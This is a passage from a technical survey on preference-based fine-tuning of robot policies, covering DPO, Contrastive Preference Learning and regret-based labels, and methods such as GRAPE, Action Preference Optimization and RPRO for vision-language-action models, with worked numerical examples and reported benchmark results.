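Σ π(a | o) [ r(o, a) − β log( π(a | o) / π₀(a | o) ) ], over all actions a

where π₀ is the reference policy. The earlier example of lowering a cup relied on the solution to this problem:

π*(a | o) = π₀(a | o) · exp(r(o, a) / β) / Z(o)

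where Z(o) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, write the objective in terms of π*:

β log Z(o) − β · KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest when π equals π*. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* gives the reward:

r(o, a) = β log( π*(a | o) / π₀(a | o) ) + β log Z(o)

The best policy therefore determines the reward of every action at o, up to a constant that is the same for all of them. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores, so the constant cancels when a judge compares two actions at the same observation. If the judge prefers a⁺ to a⁻, the loss is

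loss = −log σ( β log[ π(a⁺ | o) / π₀(a⁺ | o) ] − β log[ π(a⁻ | o) / π₀(a⁻ | o) ] )

where σ is the logistic function. Every quantity in it is a probability that one of the two policies can compute. Developers of language models call this Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), and treat a whole answer to a prompt as the single action. Researchers have since carried it over to large robot models and diffusion policies.

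In the cup example with β at 1, the best policy raised the share of slow landings from 50% to 73%. The log ratio is log(0.73 / 0.5) = 0.38 for slow and log(0.27 / 0.5) = −0.62 for fast. Both are 0.62 below the true rewards of 1 and 0, so the gap between them is still 1.

### Tasks with many steps

A robot's action also changes what it can do next. Let V*(o) be the best total that a policy can expect from o onwards, counting rewards and KL penalties, and let Q*(o, a) be the reward for taking action a plus the average of V* over the observations that may follow. The best policy now satisfies

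β log( π*(a | o) / π₀(a | o) ) = Q*(o, a) − V*(o)

The right-hand side is the optimal advantage, A*(o, a). Actions well below the best available have a strongly negative advantage. Adding up the log ratios over a segment gives

summed reward + V*(end) − V*(start) − luck

where luck is the amount by which the observations that actually followed were better than the average ones.

If two attempts start from the same place, run until the task ends and involve no chance, the extra terms cancel and the DPO loss still matches a judge who adds up rewards. Short clips from the middle of different attempts start and end in different places, so the terms don't cancel. Chance causes another error. Suppose a careless shove usually knocks a cup over but occasionally slides it into place. A judge prefers the lucky attempt, and training on that preference makes the policy more likely to shove. More recordings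 of the same shove would mostly correct this, but a small dataset may not contain them.

When recordings come from several unknown robot policies, it is hard to tell whether a bad result came from a bad policy or from bad luck. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, point out that language models largely avoid this problem, because the prompt and the response fully determine the text that comes next.

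### Regret or summed reward

The usual model assumes that people judge a segment by adding up the reward they see in it. Hejna and colleagues instead assume that people judge how far each action fell short of the best one. That shortfall is the regret, V*(o) − Q*(o, a), which is the advantage with its sign reversed. The probability of preferring a segment then depends on its summed advantages, which are exactly what the log probabilities of the best policy measure. The terms for start, end and luck are no longer a problem.

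The two assumptions can predict opposite choices. Suppose an arm has to reach a drawer handle and can move 1 cm per step. After each step, it loses one point for every centimetre between the gripper and the handle. The table leaves out KL penalties to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the start | 2 cm | 8 cm |
| Distance after each step | 3, 4, 5 cm | 7, 6, 5 cm |
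| Summed reward | −12 | −18 |
| Best possible total from the start | −1 | −28 |
| Best possible total from the end | −10 | −10 |
| Regret | 21 | 0 |

In segment A, the arm could grasp a handle almost at once but backs away from it. In segment B, it starts farther away and heads straight for the handle. A judge who compares total reward prefers A with a probability of 99.8%, only because the arm started closer, while a judge who compares regret almost certainly prefers B.

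Most people would probably choose B too. Hejna and colleagues cite earlier studies, led by their co-author Knox, in which regret described human preferences better than summed reward did. Regret also distinguishes between two segments that both miss a distant goal when only one heads towards it, whereas a reward given only at the goal is zero for both. The human judges of Enduro behaved in much this way when they gave credit for closing in on the car in front. But regret requires the judge to know the best action. Someone who doesn't realise that a drawer has to be lifted before it slides will count the lift as wasted movement.

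Cho and colleagues object that the optimal advantage isn't exactly regret, because it assumes optimal behavior after every action, regardless of which policy made the recording. Suppose a skilled policy and a clumsy one reach for the handle in the same way, but the clumsy one usually lets go a moment later. Both reaches have the same optimal advantage, though the clumsy policy will achieve less from there. If the labels reflect that difference, a learner without a record of which policy made each recording will treat the conflicting labels as noise. Their method tags each segment with the policy that recorded it and measures regret by what that policy would achieve afterward. This improved the results significantly in their simulated control tasks. A developer who has just run the policies can easily supply this information, but it may be missing from an old collection of mixed recordings.

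### One comparison with numbers

In its main form, Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) has no reference policy. It replaces the KL penalty with a bonus, weighted by α, for keeping actions varied, and A*(o, a) then equals α log π*(a | o). The loss for one comparison is

loss = −log σ( α Σ log π(a⁺ | o⁺) − α Σ log π(a⁻ | o⁻) )

where the sums run over the steps of the preferred and the rejected segment. The general formula also discounts later steps, but the MetaWorld experiments gave every step equal weight.

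Suppose a judge prefers segment C to segment D, α is 1, and the current policy gives the recorded actions these probabilities:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (preferred) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.24 | −1.43 |
| D (rejected) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.07 | −2.66 |

The difference between the sums is 1.23, so the policy's implied probability that C is preferred is σ(1.23) = 0.77, and the loss is 0.26. With α at 1, the products give the same probability, 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07) = 0.77. Training raises the log probability of each action in C with a strength of 0.23 and lowers that of each action in D with the same strength. If the judge had preferred D, the loss would have been 1.49 and the strength 0.77.

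Hejna and colleagues also tried a version that keeps the clone as a reference and divides each of the policy's probabilities by the clone's. This extends DPO to several steps. If the clone's products were 0.12 for C and 0.07 for D, the ratios would be 2 and 1, and the implied probability would be 0.67. This version also worked in many of their settings.

As with REINFORCE in *Bleeding Edge*, every action in a segment gets the same push, so D's first action becomes less likely even if it was good. Only further comparisons can make it likely again. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) examine a related ambiguity in methods that learn a score for each step from comparisons of whole segments. Because many different sets of step scores add up to the same total, reinforcement learning on single steps relies on scores that the labels don't determine. Their method also learns step scores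 but uses only the totals, cloning the recorded segments and giving more weight to those with high totals. They report better results than existing methods on simulated arms and walking robots, with labels from an oracle. They also argue that direct methods such as CPL struggle when labels are scarce.

### The conservative term

The CPL loss depends only on the gap between two segments, so it can fall or stay low while the policy makes both less likely. Hejna and colleagues give an example with three possible actions, where the data compare only the first two and each is preferred half the time. A policy that chooses each of those two half the time fits the labels perfectly, but so does one that chooses each 10% of the time and the third action, which no recording contains, the other 80%.

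Their remedy is to multiply the rejected segment's sum by a number λ between 0 and 1:

loss = −log σ( α Σ log π(a⁺ | o⁺) − λ α Σ log π(a⁻ | o⁻) )

With λ = 0.5 and α = 1, the loss in the three-action example is 0.88 for the even split and 1.43 for the policy that prefers the unseen action. When C is compared with D, the new term makes the upward push on C's actions twice as strong as the downward push on D's.

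The arm's continuous commands need this protection even more. The MetaWorld policies used a bell curve of fixed width, so log π is, apart from constants, minus the squared distance between the policy's command and the recorded one. Suppose that at one observation the preferred segment moves the gripper at 1 cm per second and the rejected segment holds it still. If the policy's command is m, the gap in the plain loss is

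−(m − 1)² + m² = 2m − 1

which keeps growing with m. The loss for this pair would go on falling as the arm moved faster and faster, far beyond anything in the recordings. With λ at 0.5, the gap becomes −(m − 1)² + 0.5m², which is largest at m = 2. The arm would still overshoot the preferred speed, but by a limited amount.

Cloning before training on the comparisons also keeps the policy near the data. In the experiments where the policy received numerical readings, Hejna and colleagues spent the first 200,000 of 500,000 training steps cloning all the segments in the preference dataset, including rejected ones. These segments came from partly trained programs rather than human demonstrators. The pretraining helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Hejna and colleagues suggest that it helps where unfamiliar actions do the most damage.

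### Six MetaWorld tasks

The tasks come from the benchmark *Meta-World* (2019). The arm has to open a drawer, open a door, press a button, slide a plate into a cabinet, sweep a puck into a hole, or move a puck from one bin to another. For each task, Hejna and colleagues trained a policy by reinforcement learning and stopped when it succeeded roughly half the time. They then recorded 2,500 attempts with extra random noise. Success rates in these attempts ranged from 16% for the button to 60% for the drawer.

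They cut segments of 64 steps from these attempts and made two kinds of dataset. The sparse dataset has 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons, with each segment in one comparison. The dense dataset has only 2,500 segments but compares every possible pair, for about 3.1 million comparisons.

The oracle that labelled each pair of segments was a policy trained until it always succeeded. Its estimates of future reward were used to calculate each segment's regret, and the segment with less regret was labelled as preferred. CPL assumes that people choose this way, so the experiments test whether it works when that assumption holds but can't show whether the assumption is true. The formula for the labels also assumes that an action always has the same result, so the experiments don't test how CPL performs when luck affects the outcome.

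Hejna and colleagues compared CPL with four other approaches:

- cloning all the segments, then only the preferred ones
- fitting a reward model and training on it by reinforcement learning from the fixed recordings (P-IQL)
- reinforcement learning with a reward model, a KL penalty and 3.84 million extra steps of fresh practice (PPO)
- cloning only the attempts with the highest true reward

When the policies received numerical readings of the arm and objects, CPL did best on five of the six tasks with sparse comparisons, often beating P-IQL by a wide margin. It did even better with dense comparisons. PPO could not consistently beat it, even with the extra practice. CPL also outperformed cloning the best attempts, so it must have learned more from the comparisons than which attempts to copy.

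CPL's advantage over P-IQL shrank with images of 64 by 64 pixels. With dense comparisons, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on one, and with sparse comparisons the two were about equal on most tasks. Small random shifts of the images during training seem to have helped P-IQL more than CPL. CPL still has a practical advantage because it trains one network instead of four. It had 2.1 million parameters to P-IQL's 9.6 million, and took 10.2 hours to train instead of 16.5.

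In a separate test with 5,000 segments, adding more comparisons among the same segments improved CPL on every task except sliding the plate. P-IQL gained less and sometimes got worse. Its reward model had been tuned for 10,000 comparisons and no longer fitted the labels well when there were more.

Dense labelling isn't realistic if people have to judge every pair. At the Atari team's estimate of 750 labels per hour, the 3.1 million comparisons would take over 4,000 hours, while the sparse set would take 13. A perfectly consistent judge could get the same information as dense labelling by sorting the segments, which would take about 25,000 well-chosen comparisons, or 33 hours.

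The reported success rates are also somewhat optimistic. The researchers tested each policy many times during training, averaged the results over neighbouring tests and repeated runs, and reported the highest average. They did the same for the other methods, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But a developer with a real arm would have to run hundreds of attempts to find out when to stop training.

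### A small test with human labels

The only human labels in the study are for simulated walking and hopping robots, not arms. They come from an existing collection with 100 preferences for each dataset that includes expert movement and 500 for each dataset recorded during training. These were too few for CPL alone, so Hejna and colleagues first trained a network to predict which of two whole segments the person would prefer, then used its predictions to label many more pairs. They skipped the cloning stage.

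| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, with expert data | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, training recordings | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, with expert data | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, training recordings | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

The scores are normalised, and higher is better. Preference Transformer fits a more elaborate reward model and then uses reinforcement learning. CPL clearly won on one dataset and clearly lost on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the labels for the dataset where it lost don't follow regret, because a single person produced them using rules planned in advance. That may be right, but any real project would count that person's labels as human preferences. The test also weakens the claim that CPL needs no extra model, because CPL relied on the preference predictor to make use of so few labels, even though the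 predictor scores pairs of segments instead of single steps.

### Using labels from earlier tasks

A reward model can save human effort in another way, by learning from tasks that the robot has already mastered. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, trained one on ten MetaWorld tasks with 25 variations each and 6,000 synthetic comparisons per variation, 1.5 million in all. Their training looks for starting parameters ψ that adapt quickly to a new task. It minimises

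Σ L_i( ψ − η ∇L_i(ψ) ), over the earlier tasks i

where L_i is the Bradley-Terry loss on task i and η is the size of one training step. The loss counts only after the step, so the parameters don't have to suit any of the tasks at first, as long as a small adjustment makes them fit.

For a new task, the policy learns from scratch by reinforcement learning while the judge answers questions about its attempts. Each time new labels arrive, the software resets the reward model to ψ and adapts it again to all the labels so far. Continuing from the previous version worked less well.

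When a program made the comparisons using the true reward, the arm reached nearly 100% success on almost all of six new tasks. It needed 200 comparisons to close a window or a door, 500 to press a button, 1,000 to open a drawer and 2,500 to sweep a puck into a hole. PEBBLE, an earlier method without the pretraining, needed about 20 times as many. Three of these tasks also appear in the CPL study, where the sparse dataset had 10,000 comparisons. These figures don't show which method uses labels better, because CPL learned from fixed recordings with the goal position visible, whereas Hejna and Sadigh hid the goal and let the arm make new attempts during training.

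The small budgets made human judging practical. One person familiar with the field gave up to 64 answers in about 45 minutes for closing the window, and up to 100 in about an hour for closing the door, while several policies trained in parallel. The software picked clips on which several reward models gave conflicting predictions, and these clips often looked identical to a person. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let the judge skip questions and chose more of the clips at random. With the pretrained model, questions were easier to answer on the two arm tasks because the arm soon touched the objects and the clips differed visibly. In another test, four people each gave 48 answers to guide a simpler two-jointed arm. The method worked until agreement between a person's answers and the true reward fell below about 75%.

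Hejna and Sadigh also moved policies trained in simulation, with synthetic labels, to a real Franka arm. On average, the arm ended about 6 cm from the target on two reaching tasks, and left a block 19 cm and 6 cm from the target on two pushing tasks. PEBBLE's average distances were larger on all four tasks, at 10 to 28 cm. Still, all four of Hejna and Sadigh's averages exceeded the limits they set for success, 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing.

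### Making a skilled clone safer

CPL clones mediocre attempts and then tries to improve on them. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a clone of high-scoring recordings that is good at its task but breaks safety limits. The tasks are simulated running, driving and navigation, with no robot arms. A program sorts the recordings by a penalty, such as one for going too fast, and picks 100 safe attempts with high rewards and 20 unsafe ones.

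The DPO loss compares two actions taken in the same situation, but two recorded attempts seldom pass through exactly the same one. The method therefore samples a second action from the current policy at each recorded observation. The recorded action counts as preferred if the recording is safe, and the sampled action does if the recording is unsafe. The clone serves as the reference policy, and training also uses a cloning loss on the safe recordings throughout.

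The pairs are guesses, because an unsafe attempt contains many harmless actions and the sampled alternative may be worse. Verma and colleagues found that over the first 200,000 steps of training, the share of pairs with contradictory labels fell from about 70% to 62% on one running task and from 54% to 38% on another, which still leaves a lot of noise. They say the cloning loss limits the damage. When they removed it, the policy became overcautious and its reward dropped sharply within 10,000 steps.

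Costs below 1 count as safe. The clone's costs ran from 1.9 to 9.8, and after fine-tuning they were below 1 on 11 of the 12 tasks. A policy that simply cloned the 100 safe attempts stayed below 1 on only six. The normalised reward fell considerably, from an average of 0.87 to 0.65 across the tasks, although Verma and colleagues say that their method keeps the original performance. On one task, in which a ball has to move fast, it fell from 0.95 to 0.41. Some of the lost reward may have been obtainable only by breaking the limits.

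### Errors outside the recordings

PREFINE samples new actions but never carries them out, so neither the program nor a person sees their results. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions assume the recordings cover the situations the policy will meet reasonably well. CPL has the same limit. Suppose a policy learns from the comparisons to pull a drawer harder, and the gripper begins to slip off the handle. If the recorded arms never pulled that hard, no segment shows a slip, so no label marks it as bad and further training on the same data won't remove it. The conservative term and the cloning loss make such departures from the recorded behavior less likely but can't correct them.

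Direct fitting doesn't produce an independent score that could reveal the policy's mistakes either. The score it implies comes from the policy's own probabilities, so an action that the policy wrongly favours also scores well. Someone has to run the new policy, watch it fail and label the new attempts, as the Atari judges did. The loss would allow training on these new labels. Hejna and colleagues propose, as future work, a version that keeps collecting human comparisons, and Cho and colleagues report that their method also works when the policy gathers new data during training.

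## Large robot models: rankings from people, corrections and scoring programs

The simulated arms in the last section ran on policies with about two million parameters, each trained for a single task. A vision-language-action model has billions of parameters, takes camera images and a written instruction such as "fold the towel", and outputs the robot's next movements. Developers first train it to copy demonstrations, then adjust it with examples of preferred and rejected behaviour. Three methods have shaped this second stage, and none of them relied on people comparing two attempts. In GRAPE, a program scored the attempts. In Action Preference Optimization and RPRO, researchers inferred preferences from the moments when an operator took over from the robot.

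### Cloning an operator's movements

Most of these models start from a network that already handles images and text, then learn by cloning operators' actions in large collections of recorded robot tasks. A team with its own robot adds a few hundred demonstrations and continues cloning on them to get its reference policy.

OpenVLA, an openly released model with seven billion parameters, produces movements much as a language model produces words. Each command to the arm consists of seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The software divides each number's range into bins, and the network assigns a probability to every bin. Multiplying the probabilities of the seven chosen bins gives the probability of the whole command, which both the ordinary cloning loss and the direct preference loss can use.

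### GRAPE: a program scores whole attempts

In *GRAPE*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had OpenVLA, already trained by cloning demonstrations, attempt each task five times. A program scored the attempts, and the best and worst formed a preference pair. The researchers trained the model on these pairs with the direct preference loss derived for simulated arms, summing the log ratios over all steps of each attempt.

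The score that decides which attempt is better has three parts:

score = 0.01 · log π(attempt) + 0.01 · exp(−total cost) + 2 · success

The first term is the log probability the policy gave its own actions, summed over the attempt. It favours actions the policy already tends to take, and also short attempts, because every extra step lowers the sum. The success term is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. To compute the cost, a vision-language model splits the task into stages, such as grasping a grape, moving it over a plate and putting it down. Other networks locate key points in the images, and GPT-4o writes a formula for each stage that penalises, for example, coming close to an obstacle.

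Zhang and colleagues chose the weights so that the three parts would count about equally. But if costs are never negative, the middle term can't exceed 0.01, so it would almost never change a ranking. Yet removing the costs in their simulated tests lowered the average success rate from 43.1% to 36.8%, so the software probably scales them in a way that the formula leaves out. Removing the success term instead lowered the rate to 34.4%. Pairing a random success with a random failure gave 34.6%, so knowing only which attempts succeeded wasn't enough either.

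For the real robot, a Franka arm, the team cloned 320 demonstrations of picking and placing objects, pressing buttons and knocking things over. The cloned policy then made 75 attempts at 15 tasks, and 30 of those attempts went into the preference data as 15 pairs. A person probably recorded which real attempts succeeded, but the program ranked them.

The team tested each model ten times on each of 30 tasks, most of which involved something new, such as an unfamiliar object or a cluttered background. GRAPE succeeded in 50.3% of attempts and the clone in 32.3%, a gap too large to be due to chance. On the four familiar tasks, the rates were 67.5% and 45%. In simulation, GRAPE's success rate was 46% higher than the clone's in relative terms on the Simpler-Env benchmark, but only 7% higher on LIBERO. Two further rounds of attempts and training on Simpler-Env raised GRAPE's success rate by less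 than two percentage points.

A scoring program can apply a new standard without anyone watching the attempts again. When the team made the cost functions stricter about collisions, the real arm's collision rate fell from 53% to 30%. A version that favoured short paths cut the average attempt from 142 steps to 126, but its collision rate rose to 58%. The program can't score anything the key points don't capture. A person would notice if the arm bruised the banana on its way to the bowl, but a score based on positions wouldn't reflect the damage.

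### Why GRAPE compares attempts instead of steps

Zhang and colleagues also trained OpenVLA with preferences on single steps. This version did worse, succeeding in 39.3% of the real attempts. They attribute this to noise in the step-level preferences.

Suppose an arm carries a banana correctly for 95 steps, then drops it in the last five. The score shows that the attempt failed but not which steps caused the failure. A step-level loss needs a better and a worse action at every step, so most of its labels for the first 95 would be arbitrary. The trajectory-level loss uses only which of two attempts went better. It makes all 100 actions in the failed attempt less likely, including the good ones. But it also makes the actions in the successful attempt more likely, and that attempt probably began in much the same way, so the two effects roughly cancel until the attempts diverge.

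This cancellation requires the two attempts to start alike, which is hard to arrange outside a simulator.

### What a pair of attempts costs on hardware

An Atari policy could play for 39 days of game time without anyone resetting the game, but someone has to put the objects back after each robot attempt. If an attempt takes 40 seconds and the reset takes another 40, the five attempts behind one GRAPE pair occupy the robot for almost seven minutes. A judge could compare two of the videos in a fraction of that time. *HELP* (2026), which concerns training on real robots, also notes the wear on the hardware and the need for a person to supervise each trial.

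Resets are never exact. If the banana lies two centimetres nearer to the arm in one attempt, that attempt may succeed for this reason alone, but the loss will credit the arm's movements. With 15 pairs, a few such accidents could matter. *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls paired attempts under the same conditions infeasible in the real world, because a robot can't undo what it has done to an object and try something else. That is too strong, since GRAPE did collect pairs on a real arm, though very few.

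Some teams build preference pairs from recordings, without running the robot. Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, draw lines on a recorded image to show how points in the scene are about to move. They treat the recorded action as preferred and an action from a different recording as rejected, so no person or scoring model has to judge the pair. After this training and a further round of cloning, OpenVLA's average success on LIBERO rose by 3.15 percentage points. Such pairs can teach the model to use the image, but they don't include the model's own mistakes.

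In *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026) have a model propose several descriptions of its next move, together with the movements. A second network ranks the proposals by how well the words match the movement. Training then updates only the part that writes the descriptions, so the rankings improve the robot's descriptions more directly than its movements. The results were comparable to those from supervised training on human descriptions.

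### Takeovers as evidence against the preceding actions

Xia and colleagues' Action Preference Optimization needs only one attempt at a time. A person watches the cloned policy and takes over with a hand controller when it gets into trouble. The software labels the ten actions before the takeover as undesirable and all others as desirable, including the person's corrections and the policy's earlier actions.

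Because the labels don't come in pairs, the loss judges each action separately. Let r be log[ π(a | o) / π₀(a | o) ], which measures how much more likely the action has become since the start of the round, and let z be the KL divergence between the two policies. Then

- loss for a desirable action = −λ_D · σ(r − z)
- loss for an undesirable action = −λ_U · σ(z − r)

This loss is based on KTO, a method for language models. It trains the policy to make desirable actions more likely and undesirable ones less likely, relative to how far the policy has moved overall.

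The weights λ_D and λ_U deal with a problem caused by the bins. Suppose the operator moved the arm 2 cm. To the network, the bin for 2.1 cm and the bin for 10 cm are both simply wrong answers, though one would hardly matter and the other might knock the object off the table. The software therefore converts the policy's choice back into a movement and measures its distance from the recorded one. Dividing that distance by the total for the training batch gives w, and

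λ_D = 1 − exp(−β_D · w), λ_U = exp(−β_U · w)

In a batch of four actions, the policy might be far off on one (w = 0.7) and close on the other three (w = 0.1 each). With both β values at 1, a desirable action gets a weight of 0.50 if it is the distant one and 0.10 if it is a close one, so training concentrates on corrections that the policy hasn't yet learned. An undesirable action gets 0.50 if it is the distant one and 0.90 if it is a close one, so training concentrates on mistakes that the policy would still make.

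The loss also never penalises the gripper's state, because an arm that was correctly holding a part in the last ten steps would otherwise learn to let go of it.

In simulation, the team cloned OpenVLA on expert demonstrations of four tasks, then collected 50 attempts with takeovers for each task. To train a real arm to fit a square piece onto a stick, the team used 100 demonstrations and 20 attempts with takeovers. The table gives success rates in percent. "Cloning with corrections" means DAgger, and the whole-attempt loss is GRAPE's, with takeovers used to determine what counts as good or bad.

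| Test | Clone | Cloning with corrections | Whole-attempt loss | Action Preference Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four simulated tasks | 40.5 | 39.0 | 41.5 | 48.0 |
| Real arm, usual setting | 65 | 65 | 75 | 85 |
| Real arm, stick moved | 25 | 10 | 40 | 55 |
| Real arm, new tablecloth | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Real arm, new stick colour | 25 | 25 | 45 | 55 |

The 7.5-point gain in simulation may be due to chance. The round percentages suggest 50 trials per task, which would make the gain only about one and a half standard errors. Each rate for the real arm comes from just 20 trials, but across all four rows the new method succeeded in 45 of 80 trials and the clone in 25 of 80, a difference that is hard to explain by chance.

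Cloning the corrections didn't help on average, and it could make the policy worse at tasks it had already learned. In a separate simulated test, Xia and colleagues trained on 20 original demonstrations and 20 attempts in altered scenes where a person had taken over. Cloning lowered average success on the original tasks from 39.3% to 30.7%, while Action Preference Optimization raised it to 45.3%. They credit the reference policy in the loss with preserving the old skills.

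The person in this method only judges whether the attempt needs help now. This adds little work, because someone has to watch an unreliable robot anyway, and the correction also demonstrates what to do instead. But the fixed window of ten actions is a crude guess at where things went wrong. Operators recorded the real demonstrations at 20 actions per second, a rate at which ten actions last half a second. If the arm grips the piece too near its edge and the piece tilts two seconds later, the method labels the lift undesirable and the bad grip desirable.

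Like a success label, a takeover can't show which of two working attempts was better. If the arm slams the piece down but still gets it onto the stick, nobody intervenes, so the slam counts as desirable.

### RPRO: going back to before the mistake

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, let the operator decide where the mistake began. When a failure is imminent, the operator interrupts the robot and picks an earlier moment, and the robot rewinds its arms to the position they held then. The movement between that moment and the interruption becomes the rejected behaviour. A headset shows the camera image from the earlier moment so that the operator can put the objects back where they were. The operator then performs the movement correctly, and this becomes the preferred behaviour.

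The rollback horizon is how far the robot rewinds. If a USB plug strikes the rim of its socket because the arm tilted it two seconds earlier, the operator can go back to before the tilt. The rejected and preferred stretches then start from nearly the same situation, and the robot has made only one attempt. The reset still takes work, and in a survey of the operators, about 56% of answers agreed that it was quick and easy, compared with roughly 80% or more for questions on other aspects of the system.

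#### Filling in the missing actions

The two recordings start together and then diverge. If the plug has drifted a centimetre to the left in the rejected recording, that recording shows the wrong action from that position, but nobody has demonstrated the right one. Wu and colleagues construct the right action by interpolation.

The policy plans one second of movement at a time, as a chunk of 50 steps. For a position on the rejected path, the software finds the nearest point on the corrected path, judging by the gripper's position, angle and opening. It draws a smooth curve from that position to a point 35 steps further along the correction, then copies the correction for the remaining 15 steps. The result becomes the preferred chunk, and the 50 steps the robot took become the rejected one.

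On the corrected path and in the original demonstrations, the same action appears on both sides of the comparison, which then cancels out. This leaves only cloning and a pull towards the reference policy.

No robot carried out the invented movements before training, so one could in principle pass through the wall of the socket. To reduce this risk, the software doesn't start any movement from the last second of the rejected path, where the plug may be almost touching the rim. Wu and colleagues observed no failures that they could trace to the interpolation.

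#### A loss that holds both actions in place

RPRO, short for Robotic Flow-matching Proximalized Preference Optimization, adjusts two models from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5. These don't use bins. They begin with random numbers and repeatedly predict a velocity that moves the numbers towards a usable movement, a technique called flow matching. The probability of a finished movement is hard to compute, so the method uses the average squared error of the predicted velocity, ℓ(a), as a stand-in for −log π(a | o). The implied reward is

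r(a) = (β / 2) · [ ℓ₀(a) − ℓ(a) ]

where ℓ₀ is the reference policy's error. The reward is positive when the new policy fits the action better than the reference policy does. The preference loss for one pair is

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) − ½ Σ [ log σ(r) + log σ(−r) ], summed over both actions

The first part is the ordinary direct loss, which can stay low while both actions become less likely, as happened with the simulated arms. The second part prevents this because it is smallest when both rewards are zero. If training drives r⁺ to −100 and r⁻ to −105, the first part is below 0.01, but the second is 102.5. When the rewards are 1 and −1, the second part is only 1.6. Training also clones the preferred action, and the cloning loss has three times the weight of the preference loss.

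This danger appeared in a packing task. After one round, the full method succeeded 94% of the time from familiar starting positions and 91% from unfamiliar ones. Training with the ordinary direct loss alone gave 13% and 5%, and the implied reward for the correct actions fell to around −100. As with exploiting a reward model, the loss improved while the behaviour collapsed, even though there was no separate reward model. Adding cloning to the direct loss recovered most of the performance, with success rates of 87% and 70%.

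#### Three rounds on a two-armed robot

The policy went through three rounds of corrections and training, each using the previous policy as its reference. In the first round, each training batch was 80% new pairs and 20% demonstrations. In later rounds, each batch was 70% new pairs, 15% pairs from earlier rounds and 15% demonstrations. The new pairs contain the policy's current mistakes, while the older data keep it from losing earlier corrections and its original skills.

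All the tests used a real two-armed robot. The table shows final success rates for π0.5, averaged over three training runs with 100 attempts each. Every method started from the same clone. The first cloning column merges the corrections with the demonstrations, and the second uses RPRO's batch proportions.

| Task | Demonstrations | Pairs | Cloning, merged data | Cloning, RPRO's proportions | Whole-attempt loss | RPRO |
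|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing cosmetics | 773 | 100 | 86 | 93 | 95 | 99 |
| Capping a pen | 298 | 161 | 86 | 92 | 93 | 99 |
| Plugging in a USB lamp | 389 | 90 | 82 | 89 | 91 | 95 |
| Filling a pencil case | 300 | 136 | 85 | 87 | 90 | 93 |

RPRO beat ordinary cloning with corrections by about 12 points on average. Nearly half of that gain came from changing the batch proportions alone, and the remaining six points or so came from also using the rejected movements. A team that already collects corrections should probably try changing the proportions first, since that requires no new loss. RPRO was also faster, packing the cosmetics in 17 seconds, compared with 30 for cloning with merged data.

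Step-level comparisons worked better than whole-attempt comparisons here, but worse in GRAPE. Wu and colleagues argue that a whole-attempt loss gives each step too weak a training signal. Suppose the policy favours the preferred action by a log ratio of only 0.05 per step. Over 100 steps the gap reaches 5, and with β at 1 the loss scales each step's gradient by only 0.007, even though the policy has barely changed at any step. A loss on a single step with a gap of 0.05 would scale the gradient by 0.49.

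The labels also differed. GRAPE's labels recorded only how each attempt turned out, whereas for RPRO an operator marked where the robot went wrong and showed a better movement from nearly the same place. Step-level losses seem to work when the labels contain real information about individual steps. The comparison is imperfect because whole attempts used so much memory that the team had to leave out some of their steps.

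RPRO also uses no human rankings and treats the operator's movement as better than the policy's, as the automatic labels in Atari did. This is a safer assumption in RPRO because the operator only steps in when the policy is about to fail. But an awkward correction is still labelled as preferred. If the policy finds a better way to cap a pen than the operator's, no label records it, because the operator has no reason to interrupt.

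### Corrections or more demonstrations

People could record more demonstrations instead of spending hours watching and correcting a robot. GRAPE doesn't test whether this would work as well, because its cloned policy received neither extra demonstrations nor the 75 additional attempts.

Xia and colleagues did make the comparison in simulation, updating their policy after every 20 attempts with takeovers and training a clone on the same number of expert demonstrations. Their method did better as the data grew, while the clone gained less and less from each additional batch. The policy also needed less help from the operator over time.

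An operator drives the arm throughout a demonstration but only during part of a corrected attempt, though they have to watch the whole attempt. If driving is the tiring part, comparing equal numbers of attempts may understate the advantage of corrections. On a real robot, resets and emergency stops could reduce that advantage.

Wu and colleagues held the human corrections constant and varied only how training used them. After one round of packing, cloning the corrected movements gave 90% success from familiar positions and 75% from unfamiliar ones, compared with RPRO's 94% and 91%. The rejected movements therefore helped most from unfamiliar positions. The comparison doesn't show whether 100 new demonstrations of the whole task, started from those positions, would have helped as much.

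### People ranking a humanoid's attempts

People still compare robot videos. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a person labelled five pairs of clips for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer, and software extended these labels to thousands of other pairs. The resulting policies outperformed one cloned from the demonstrations, half of which were failures. But each policy was small and trained for a single task, and each test had only ten attempts.

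*CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used human comparisons with a large robot model, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device. Outsiders can't see this model's parameters or action probabilities. They can only send training data to Google's fine-tuning service and receive a cloned policy, so they can't use any of the three losses above.

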